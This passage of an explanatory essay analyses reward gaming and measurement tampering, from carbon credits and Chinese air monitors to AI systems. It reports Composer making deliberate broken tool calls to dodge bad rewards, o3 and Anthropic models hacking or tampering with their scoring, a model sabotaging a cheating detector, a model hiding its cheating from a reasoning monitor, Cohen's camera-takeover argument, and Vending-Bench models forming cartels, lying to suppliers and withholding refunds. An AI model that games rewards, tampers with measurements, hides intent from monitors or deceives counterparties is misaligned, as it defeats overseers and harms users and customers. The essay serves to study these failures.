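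The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that the researchers "can not prove the fraud" and can only point to what the plants did once they could earn credits. But gaming doesn't require fraud, and the plants had destroyed the gas they claimed to have destroyed. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that credits for some waste gases could bring in more than it cost to make the main product. This in effect made the waste the more valuable product, and a plant could keep making more of it, unlike a hospital trimming its waiting list.

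### Credits against a baseline

Carbon credits are especially easy to game because they reward a difference:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

The *baseline* is what the project would have emitted if nobody could earn credits. An inspector can measure actual emissions, but the baseline can only be estimated because it describes something that didn't happen. A developer can therefore earn credits by reducing emissions or by raising the estimated baseline. The Russian plants raised theirs by producing more waste gas, all of which counted as gas they would otherwise have released.

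A developer can also propose a project that was going to happen anyway. Suppose a wind farm is already profitable without credits. The true baseline includes the wind farm, so it should earn no credits, but the developer knows this better than the inspector and can claim that the alternative was a coal plant. Such projects are the cheapest to offer because the credits don't have to fund anything. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that many credited projects in the two countries were already under way when their developers noticed the scheme. National governments supervised 97% of the projects themselves.

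In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined rigorous studies of 2,346 projects, which account for about a fifth of all the credits issued up to then. They estimate that less than 16% of these projects' credits represent real reductions. The figure is 11% for efficient cooking stoves, 16% for destroying SF₆ and 25% for preventing deforestation. For wind power, they found no statistically significant reduction. HFC-23 projects did best, at 68%, even though they are the most notorious. Most of the gas they destroyed would otherwise have ended up in the air, while many of the wind farms would have been built without credits. Gaming doesn't account for all the missing reductions, since a developer can also overestimate a baseline in good faith.

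The fitness formula has the same weakness, because it rewards the fall in resting heart rate since the start. An assistant could suggest a lot of strong coffee during the first week. The watch would correctly record a high starting heart rate, and the assistant would earn extra points every morning once the user cut down. Silver and Sutton's suggested metric for global warming, carbon dioxide levels, has no project baseline to inflate. However, it wouldn't register HFC-23 at all, and it changes too slowly for an agent to tell which of its actions helped.

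### How Composer learned to avoid bad marks

Some organisations don't game their targets. Bevan and Hood call those that report their own failures "saints" and those that at least don't manipulate their figures "honest triers". They worry that targets gradually turn both kinds into gamers, as the organisations see that honesty leaves them worse off. Reinforcement learning puts similar pressure on an agent by design, because it reinforces whatever behaviour earned a reward.

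Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has described this happening with Composer, its commercial model that writes and edits software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor had mostly trained the model in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer well but not the person using it, so Cursor began training the model on real users' responses as well.

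Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) from programmers' sessions with the current version of Composer, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs tests to check that the new version isn't noticeably worse, and releases it to users. Because the cycle is short, Composer learns almost entirely from the behaviour of its current version. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it still helps.

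Cursor measured the effect on a version called Composer 1.5 by giving some users the newly trained model and others the old one. The new model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new model also responded 10.3% faster. These are modest improvements in things programmers care about, and they are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, because a programmer has to see what the edit does before deciding to keep it. But Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margin of error.

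Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved *tool calls*, the fixed-format requests it makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure never counted.

A simple example shows why broken calls increased Composer's reward. Suppose that a successful task earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1 point, and a broken call earns 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so a broken call scores higher. The same is true whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the reward by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then lose 1 point, so trying would score higher on average even with a 20% chance of success. The school prize scheme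 in Kenya used the same safeguard when it gave a very low score to any enrolled pupil who missed the exam.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making an edit that looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons similarly became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once hospitals' death rates were public.

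This exploit was harder to fix, because a programmer who gives vague instructions may well want Composer to ask what they mean. Penalising every question would have encouraged it to guess. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits. Jackson and colleagues say the rate would otherwise have fallen steeply, but they don't explain how the new function separates useful questions from evasive ones.

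### Whether real users catch the exploits

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real users creates more opportunities for *reward hacking*, the usual machine learning term for both gaming and measurement tampering. But they argue that real users also make hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if they don't. Each attempted hack then serves as a "bug report" about the reward.

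This is partly right, because a programmer who asks for a working login page and gets a pointless question will probably be annoyed, while a simulation has no real user to annoy. But Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with catching either exploit. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring, and the paper doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. In both cases, engineers had to change the reward before it penalised the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether the reward captures what users want.

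Engineers can also catch unwanted behaviour in a simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor watched for such new habits during simulated training and sometimes added rewards to discourage them. Having staff who look for odd behaviour may matter more than having real users.

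Cursor is also reporting on its own product and can describe only the exploits it has found. Both exploits in its account were easy to spot, since broken tool calls and missing edits show up in a simple count within days. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it learned to write code that works when the programmer tries it but is hard to change six months later, the programmer would keep the edit and not complain, and Cursor would record a success.

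## Tampering with the measurement

*Measurement tampering* makes a reading false by changing the sensor, the record or the person who reports. Composer did not do this; it avoided bad marks without putting a false figure into Cursor's records. Choosing a better metric does not protect against tampering, because an agent that controls the reading can raise any metric.

### From footsteps to a training update

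Suppose the user of the fitness assistant walks 9,000 steps. The watch's motion sensor registers the movement, and a database stores the day's total. The next morning, a program reads the total, applies the points formula and outputs a reward. A training program then uses the reward to update the assistant's neural network. An agent, or a person acting on its advice, could interfere at any point after the walk itself:

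| Link | What it normally does | How it could be altered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Counts the user's steps | Someone straps the watch to a shaking machine |
| Record | Stores the total | The assistant changes 9,000 to 90,000 |
| Reward computation | Gives a point per thousand steps | The assistant rewrites the formula to give a point per step |
| Learning update | Trains the network on every day's reward | The assistant deletes the bad days from the training data |

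Each link needs its own protection. A step counter in the user's phone would expose steps faked by shaking the watch, and a copy of the data that the assistant can't edit would expose changes to the record. Neither would reveal a rewritten formula, because the step counts would still be correct. When the reward depends on a user's report of a headache, the user is the sensor, and the assistant could tamper by persuading the user to report less pain.

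Composer's broken tool calls kept failed tasks out of the training data, which came close to altering the learning update. This would have been tampering if Composer had deleted the examples itself, but Cursor's own rule discarded them, so it was gaming.

### Three hard cases

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to decide what counts as tampering. A designer expects a certain relationship between a reading and the thing that matters for the task, and allows for some variation, such as a robot's camera showing something different when the robot turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the intended range, for instance by holding a picture in front of the lens. The reading has to be compared with what the designer cares about, because the camera still accurately shows the picture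 in front of it.

Shaking a watch to raise its step count is tampering. The motion is real, but the reading is false because the user hasn't taken any steps. The example comes from *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a critique of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Byrnes also imagines an AI that forces its user to exercise endlessly on pain of death. That would be gaming, since the step count would be accurate, and it shows that gaming can do far more harm than tampering.

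An assistant that gets its user to take a sedative could be either gaming the reward formula or tampering with the measurement. If the drug lengthens sleep, the assistant has gamed a formula that rewards sleep of any kind. If the drug only makes the user lie stiller while awake, the assistant has tampered with the measurement by changing the relationship between sleep and movement that the tracker relies on. The assistant would receive the same reward in both cases and might not know which it had done.

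From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This is the hardest of the three cases because the laboratory's instruments read correctly, the records were accurate, and the regulators applied the right limit.

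The reading accurately described one car on one day in a laboratory, but regulators used it as a sample of ordinary driving. The software made it unrepresentative of ordinary driving, which is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition. American law also banned such software, so using it wasn't gaming within the rules. More accurate laboratory instruments would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

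Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with inputs as a kind of gaming, so the boundary between gaming and tampering depends partly on how people use the words. The distinction still matters because designers have to fix gaming by changing what the formula rewards, and tampering by securing the measurement or taking it somewhere the agent doesn't expect.

### When an agent gains from tampering

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams* to work out when an agent would gain from tampering. A diagram has a node for each relevant thing, such as the agent's action, the state of the world, the reward formula and the reward, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't prove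 that one exists, because the agent may have nothing to gain even when there is such a path.

The fitness assistant is meant to earn reward through advice that influences the user's steps, but it could also earn reward by influencing the formula. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the formula mistakenly rewards rocks. If the robot visits the user's square, the user corrects the formula. On two other squares, the robot can change the formula itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by making the formula reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both.

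One remedy is for the agent to judge all its plans by its current formula. A plan to rewrite the fitness formula tomorrow is worthless under today's formula, because it wouldn't make the user walk any further. But this remedy can also give the agent a reason to resist correction. If it foresees that a new formula would change its later behaviour, it will try to keep the old one. In the example, the robot avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.

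Everitt and colleagues propose having the agent plan as if it would always follow its current formula, even though its designers may change it. The agent then gains nothing by seeking or avoiding a correction, and the robot ends up collecting diamonds. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper with the formula, provided that the formula affects the world only through the agent's actions. That condition might not hold if, for example, people could read the formula and used it to decide whether to cooperate with the agent.

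None of this protects the inputs, since today's formula gives 90 points for 90,000 recorded steps whether or not anyone took them. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use the researcher Bill Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An assistant that has arranged for the watch to be shaken would know that the user is still on the sofa. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misreads. The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time.

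In a different approach, the agent has to find out the right reward formula. It treats user feedback as evidence about what the user wants, so it gains nothing by forging evidence for itself. It might still seek more evidence in unpleasant ways, for example by interrogating the user. The designer also has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what people want, and a mistake in this specification could lead the agent to ignore a valid correction.

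These proofs concern idealised agents. Everitt and colleagues left developing and testing practical algorithms based on them to later work. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward system would keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent might get around most defences.

### A perfect metric seen through a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that tampering would remain a problem even with a perfect metric. They consider an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because something about the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

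Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent could model its reward as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both models fit all its past experience equally well, because the two numbers have always been the same.

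The agent can test what determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees. Cohen argues that the best way for the agent to maximise its reward is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. At the extreme, that means taking over the world, because people would otherwise switch the agent off and would want to grow food with energy that the agent could use to guard the camera.

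The conclusion depends on six assumptions, most of which Cohen thinks could fail in some circumstances:

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | When it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | The task is narrow enough to do well without working out the goal along the way |
| It plans rationally and tests hypotheses when the information is worth having | Designers deliberately build an agent that doesn't, such as a very pessimistic one |
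| It finds the camera hypothesis about as plausible as the box hypothesis | In chess, "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| It can experiment cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some way to gain enough power | It can only show text to a person who is sealed in with it until its task ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible | Cohen considers this one fairly clear |

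The assumption that an agent gives up little reward by experimenting, compared with what it could gain, depends heavily on its horizon. Suppose the agent now gets a reward of 0.5 a day, would get 1 if it controlled the camera's view, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera hypothesis is right. Suppose too that it must give up one day's reward to run the test. Over the next ten days, the expected benefit of the test is 0.01 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.05, which is less than the 0.5 it gives up. Over a thousand days, the expected benefit is 5. An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton propose, which pursues rewards for months or years, would have much more reason to experiment than one that answers a single question.

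Designers could try to teach the agent that covering the camera earns no reward by covering it themselves a few times during training and pressing a button that cancels the reward. Cohen argues that the agent could then suppose that its reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated, and he thinks it is worth studying whether designers could make it complicated enough for an agent to dismiss.

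Cohen also doubts that a very advanced agent would tamper in small ways, because people would notice and shut it down. This makes his argument hard to test, since an agent that behaves well could be safe or could be waiting to tamper. The earlier steps of the argument are more persuasive than the last ones. Any grounded reward must reach the agent through some physical channel, and an agent that understands the channel can consider altering it. But a thought experiment with a box provides little evidence about whether the agent could then take over the world.

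### Whether agents pursue reward at all

Cohen's argument assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed this in an influential 2022 essay, arguing that reward shapes an agent during training but that the trained agent doesn't necessarily want it. The hosts of Hear This Idea raised this objection with Cohen, using dogs as an analogy. Giving a dog treats may teach it to love treats, but a breeder who keeps choosing the best sheepdog in each litter gets dogs that are good with sheep and know nothing about the breeder's standards.

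On this view, an assistant rewarded for its user's step count might acquire a habit of suggesting walks. If it later discovered that it could edit the step count, nothing in its training would have made editing attractive. Byrnes compares this to the way many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brains would register the drugs as rewarding.

An agent doesn't have to care about the reward signal to tamper with it. Byrnes points out that some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. In effect, they edit their own reward function to fit what they already value. An agent might similarly change its reward formula, or stop its designers from changing it, to protect a goal that has little to do with reward.

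Others reply that training can produce an agent that does pursue reward. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes two neural networks, trained by the same method, that must choose between a left and a right lever. Only the left lever gives a reward. A simple network learns a habit of choosing left, and if someone stops training it and swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left indefinitely. A network that also receives a history of its past rewards as input learns to track reward. After the swap, it chooses left a few times, perhaps five, then switches to right without further training.

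A general assistant would probably resemble the second network, because it has to work out what each new user wants from the signals it receives. Cohen similarly argues that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games can do well only by paying attention to the score. The assistants that Silver and Sutton describe would also keep learning while they act. *Two notions of a goal* points out that Turner's distinction between an agent's training and its choices is less clear in such cases, because both happen at once.

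However, switching to the lever that gives rewards isn't tampering. No one could learn whether the second network would tamper unless it had some way to alter the rewards. An agent's goals also matter less if it discovers tampering by accident during training. If an assistant edits a record by mistake and earns a large reward, training makes the edit more likely, just as it made Composer's broken tool calls more likely. Turner's argument applies mainly to whether an agent would seek out forms of tampering it has never tried.

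### Altered answer sheets and blocked air monitors

People may tamper with a measurement when their jobs depend on it. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for signs that teachers or school administrators in Chicago had changed their pupils' answers on standardised tests. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and in which many pupils gave the same run of answers, especially to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and that even fairly small changes in incentives affected how common it was.

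In spring 2002, Chicago's school system used this method to choose classes for a retest that teachers did not control. Scores fell sharply in the classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, as did randomly chosen classes. The method could therefore distinguish excellent teaching from cheating, which was impossible from scores alone. It would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers, so the estimate is a minimum.

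Distortion can be much larger when the people judged by a measurement also report it, as China's air pollution figures show. Local officials' careers depended partly on air quality, and for years local governments collected and reported the data, until the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the figures just before and after the change. Reported levels of PM10, a type of fine dust, immediately rose 35% and stayed higher, while satellite measurements showed no matching change.

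That means the old figures were about a quarter lower than the new ones. Since the equipment changed too, falsification may not explain the whole difference. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that people had been breathing polluted air without protection because of the earlier figures.

Automation protected air-quality records from alteration, but officials could still tamper with the sensors. In early 2016, environmental officials in a district of Xi'an, in north-west China, repeatedly entered an automatic monitoring station and blocked its air inlet with cotton yarn. The monitor accurately measured the air that passed through the yarn and sent those readings to Beijing. A court later sentenced seven people to between 15 and 22 months in prison. Prison cannot deter an agent that optimises a reward, but designers can penalise any tampering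 they detect.

### Models that interfere with their own scoring

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether milder misbehaviour could lead to tampering. Researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded first flattery and then increasingly serious dishonesty. They then gave it a task in which it could change the program that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1% of attempts. The low rate fits Turner's view that training doesn't readily produce agents that seek reward for its own sake, but the model did sometimes tamper without having been trained to.

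Interference with scoring became much more common in 2025, as companies trained models harder on tasks that a computer can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. These figures cover both tampering with the scoring and gaming it through loopholes. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. When METR asked o3 whether its behaviour fitted what the user wanted, it consistently answered no.

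Another Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), found that learning to cheat on tasks can lead a model to misbehave in situations where cheating earns it nothing. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When they later asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. The researchers had made the cheating easier to discover than it would normally be, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by itself.

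In all of these cases, the model could use the computer that did the scoring. A thermometer on a mountain is harder for a model to alter, but its readings are saved to a file before they are turned into a reward. An assistant that manages a user's health data or a company's accounts would need access to many such files to do its job. Google DeepMind's MONA experiments have also produced multi-step tampering, which depends on how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning.

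### Detecting a false reading

Taking several measurements of the same thing makes tampering harder, but an agent could falsify them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) studied this problem using four datasets in which each text came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. In some cases the measurements were all positive because the outcome was real, and in others because of tampering. A detector had to tell these cases apart, with correct labels available only for simpler examples without tampering.

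Some of the techniques examine a language model's internal activity. The hope is that a model that can predict the measurements represents "the user walked" differently from "something shook the watch", even though it predicts a high step count in both cases. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four collections, but did worse than a detector with correct labels could. The models are now old, and the benchmarks tested detectors on prepared texts. The paper recommends that future work train an agent on such measurements and check directly whether it succeeds at the real task.

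Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models trained to behave differently in certain situations and tried to detect the difference from their internal activity. Detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another for cheating on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, penalising the model whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but learned to pass the monitor by leaving its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

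## Profit as a reward and the harm it leaves out

Profit captures much more of what people value than heart rate or exam marks do, because it rises when a business provides something people will pay for and falls when the business uses up labour or materials that other people want. Economists have a serious argument that, under certain conditions, a business pursuing only profit also serves many other values. But a business can often make more money by undermining those conditions, and a capable agent might be very good at finding ways to do so.

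### What a profit figure adds up

Suppose a vending machine sells lemonade at $2 a can. Each can costs the owner $1, and a passer-by would have paid up to $3, so the sale leaves each of them $1 better off. The cost reflects what other buyers would have paid for the sugar, the aluminium and the driver's time. A profit therefore means the owner has turned these inputs into something people value more, and a loss usually means the owner has wasted them.

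Friedrich Hayek described the appeal of this in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. An agent rewarded for profit would likewise respond to the wants and shortages of millions of strangers. Prices also supply the weights in a profit formula, so nobody has to choose them the way the writer of the fitness formula had to decide how many steps were worth an hour of sleep.

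In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu formalised the argument. They imagined an economy in which every firm maximises profit, no buyer or seller is big enough to influence prices, everyone knows what they are buying, and everything people care about has a price. No rearrangement of such an economy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The outcome can still be terrible, because people's wants affect prices only in proportion to the money they can spend. For example, a firm earns nothing from a medicine for people who can't afford it, even if the medicine would save many lives.

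Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, but even he limited this to "open and free competition without deception or fraud". A reward computed from a bank balance is the same whether or not the profit was earned within those limits.

### What an optimiser gains when the conditions fail

Suppose three people pass the vending machine, and they value a can of lemonade at $4, $3 and $2. If there are rival machines nearby, competition pushes the price down to about the $1 that a can costs. All three people buy one and are $6 better off in total. Without rivals, the machine makes the most profit by charging $3, which earns it $4 on two cans. The customers' gain shrinks from $6 to $1, and the third person goes without a drink they valued at more than it cost to supply. An agent could earn that $4 by buying up the other machines,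 driving them out of business or agreeing a price with them, without improving the lemonade.

Sellers can also profit from buyers' poor information. If the label falsely claims that the lemonade improves memory, someone who would have paid $2 for an ordinary drink might pay $3.50. The seller's extra $1.50 of profit is entirely the buyer's loss. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that wherever a firm can profit by fooling customers, some firm will, and honest rivals may lose business to it. Reviews, guarantees and the hope of repeat business help keep sellers honest, but they work better for lemonade, which people can judge at the first sip, than for a pension, which they may not be able to judge for thirty years.

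Profit also leaves out costs that fall on people who neither buy nor sell. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus estimated the damage from air pollution for each American industry in "Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy" (2011). For coal-fired power stations, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times the industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus the inputs it buys from other industries. A power station can therefore be profitable while doing more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of neglect, but here a government can sometimes fix it by taxing the damage, so that profit includes the harm as a cost.

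All three conditions depend partly on what firms do. A company can spend money on improving its product or on persuading legislators not to tax its pollution, and a profit-maximiser will choose whichever brings the better return. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it takes the rules of the market as given.

### Pricing programs that learn from profit

Of the AI systems researchers have studied, pricing programs come closest to the proposal, because some of them learn by trial and error with profit as the reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which each seller used a simple reinforcement learning program. Each round, a program took the previous round's prices as input, chose its own price from a list of fifteen, and received the resulting profit as its reward. The programs couldn't send each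 other messages, and they weren't designed to cooperate.

To measure how far prices rose, the researchers calculated

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A value of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition, and a value of 1 means they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms would. The programs reached about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three, and 0.56 with four.

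Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs had learned to collude or had simply failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable, since either could explain the high prices. They forced one program to undercut its rival. The rival responded as if it had learned to punish competition, cutting its own price in the next round and making the undercutting unprofitable. Over the next few rounds, both programs gradually returned to high prices. Learning this behavior depends on how much weight the programs give to later rewards, because the threat of a price war doesn't deter a program that ignores them.

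The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market where costs and customers never changed. A real company would go bankrupt long before then, and critics have doubted that anything similar could happen outside a simulation.

German fuel stations provide some evidence that it can. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the price changes that these stations must report to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in about 2017, but nobody publishes a list of the stations that use it. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing, such as a much faster response to a rival's price.

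Stations with no local competitor earned no more after they adopted the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose if both did, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the paper. If the software had only been good at predicting demand, the isolated stations should have benefited too. Margins also took about a year to start rising, which fits with the programs gradually learning not to compete. However, the researchers couldn't examine the software, so they don't know whether it learned from profit or just followed rules that happened to keep prices high.

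This is gaming in the sense used for hospitals and carbon credits. The extra profit is real and accurately recorded, but it comes from drivers paying more for the same petrol. If the two firms' programs never communicate, the firms may not have broken any law, because competition law generally requires an agreement.

### Language models that learn from sales

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou tested the information condition by training two small open language models to win over an audience. In three separate tasks, the models wrote sales pitches for products, election messages for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played the customers, voters and readers, and chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In a second version, the two models also learned to predict what the audience had thought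 of each message.

They used another language model to check the messages for deception and other misconduct before and after training. The main results were as follows:

| Task | Gain in what the training rewarded | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
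| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misconduct increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth. The percentages are relative to each model's starting rate, so the 188.6% increase means disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it.

The sales task resembles the lemonade with the false label. A simulated customer chose a product after reading about it but never received it, so could not return it, complain or warn anyone else. The sale counted as a success whether or not the pitch was true. Rewarding a user's approval of advice they haven't tried yet has much the same weakness. A reward based on profit after refunds and repeat orders would have penalised deception, but only where customers eventually discovered it.

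Every message competed with a rival, and this competition seems to have made things worse, as Akerlof and Shiller would expect. The experiment shows that a modest amount of training on sales can make a model less honest, but its exact percentages are probably a poor guide to real markets. The audience and the judge were both language models, which may respond to exaggeration differently from people, and both trained models were far weaker than the strongest available in 2025.

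### A simulated year with a vending machine

Much more capable models have run a whole simulated business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and runs the business for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints from customers, who may ask for refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some go out of business. The instructions say that the model will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. If it fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

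Andon Labs only instructs the models to make money and does not train them on the results, so these runs are further from Silver and Sutton's proposal than the pricing programs or El and Zou's models are. They show what a model with ordinary training does when given a bank balance as its goal. In a separate version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately.

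The comparison covers four Anthropic models released in 2026. The balances are averages for a model running a machine alone, while the price-fixing took place in the Arena and in other simulations with several agents.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing | Organised a cartel | Joined cartels | Started cartels | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
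| False claims to suppliers | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds | Promised some and did not pay | No false promises found | Reasoned that it could skip one | Paid very few |
| Balance when alone | $8,018 | Less than Opus 4.6 | Less than Opus 4.7, which made $10,937 | $11,182 |

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Opus 4.6 got its competitors to raise the price of bottled water to $3, sent them to expensive suppliers, and months later denied having done so. According to the website Claude World, it falsely told one supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% discount. The model's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and put the savings at hundreds of dollars.

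Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less than earlier models did and did not engage in deception. When it did collude, its reasoning still showed awareness of what it was doing. In one run, it considered whether anyone would report it, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down such schemes, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas older models had often given ethical reasons.

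The deception returned with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Fable 5 was the only model to start cartels across five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This may be partly because it wrote to other agents about six times as often, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordinating. Early in one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

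According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented rival quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. According to a Japanese summary on TechFeed, Opus 5 also rejected one price agreement because it might break American competition law, then offered a truce while privately planning to keep undercutting on its most profitable products. The agents could report each other to management, which never intervened.

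These comparisons are rough because the models faced different opponents, and a model that meets a willing partner has more chances to collude. But Andon Labs used a strict definition of lying in the supplier negotiations it analysed in September. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

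### Whether honesty cost money

Opus 4.8 was the best behaved of the four models but did worse than Opus 4.6, though most of its losses had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also left its machine mostly empty for long periods and charged far more for a Coke than its competitors, even after customers had stopped buying. When Andon Labs reduced the model's reasoning, its results improved considerably, perhaps because it could then keep more of the business in memory.

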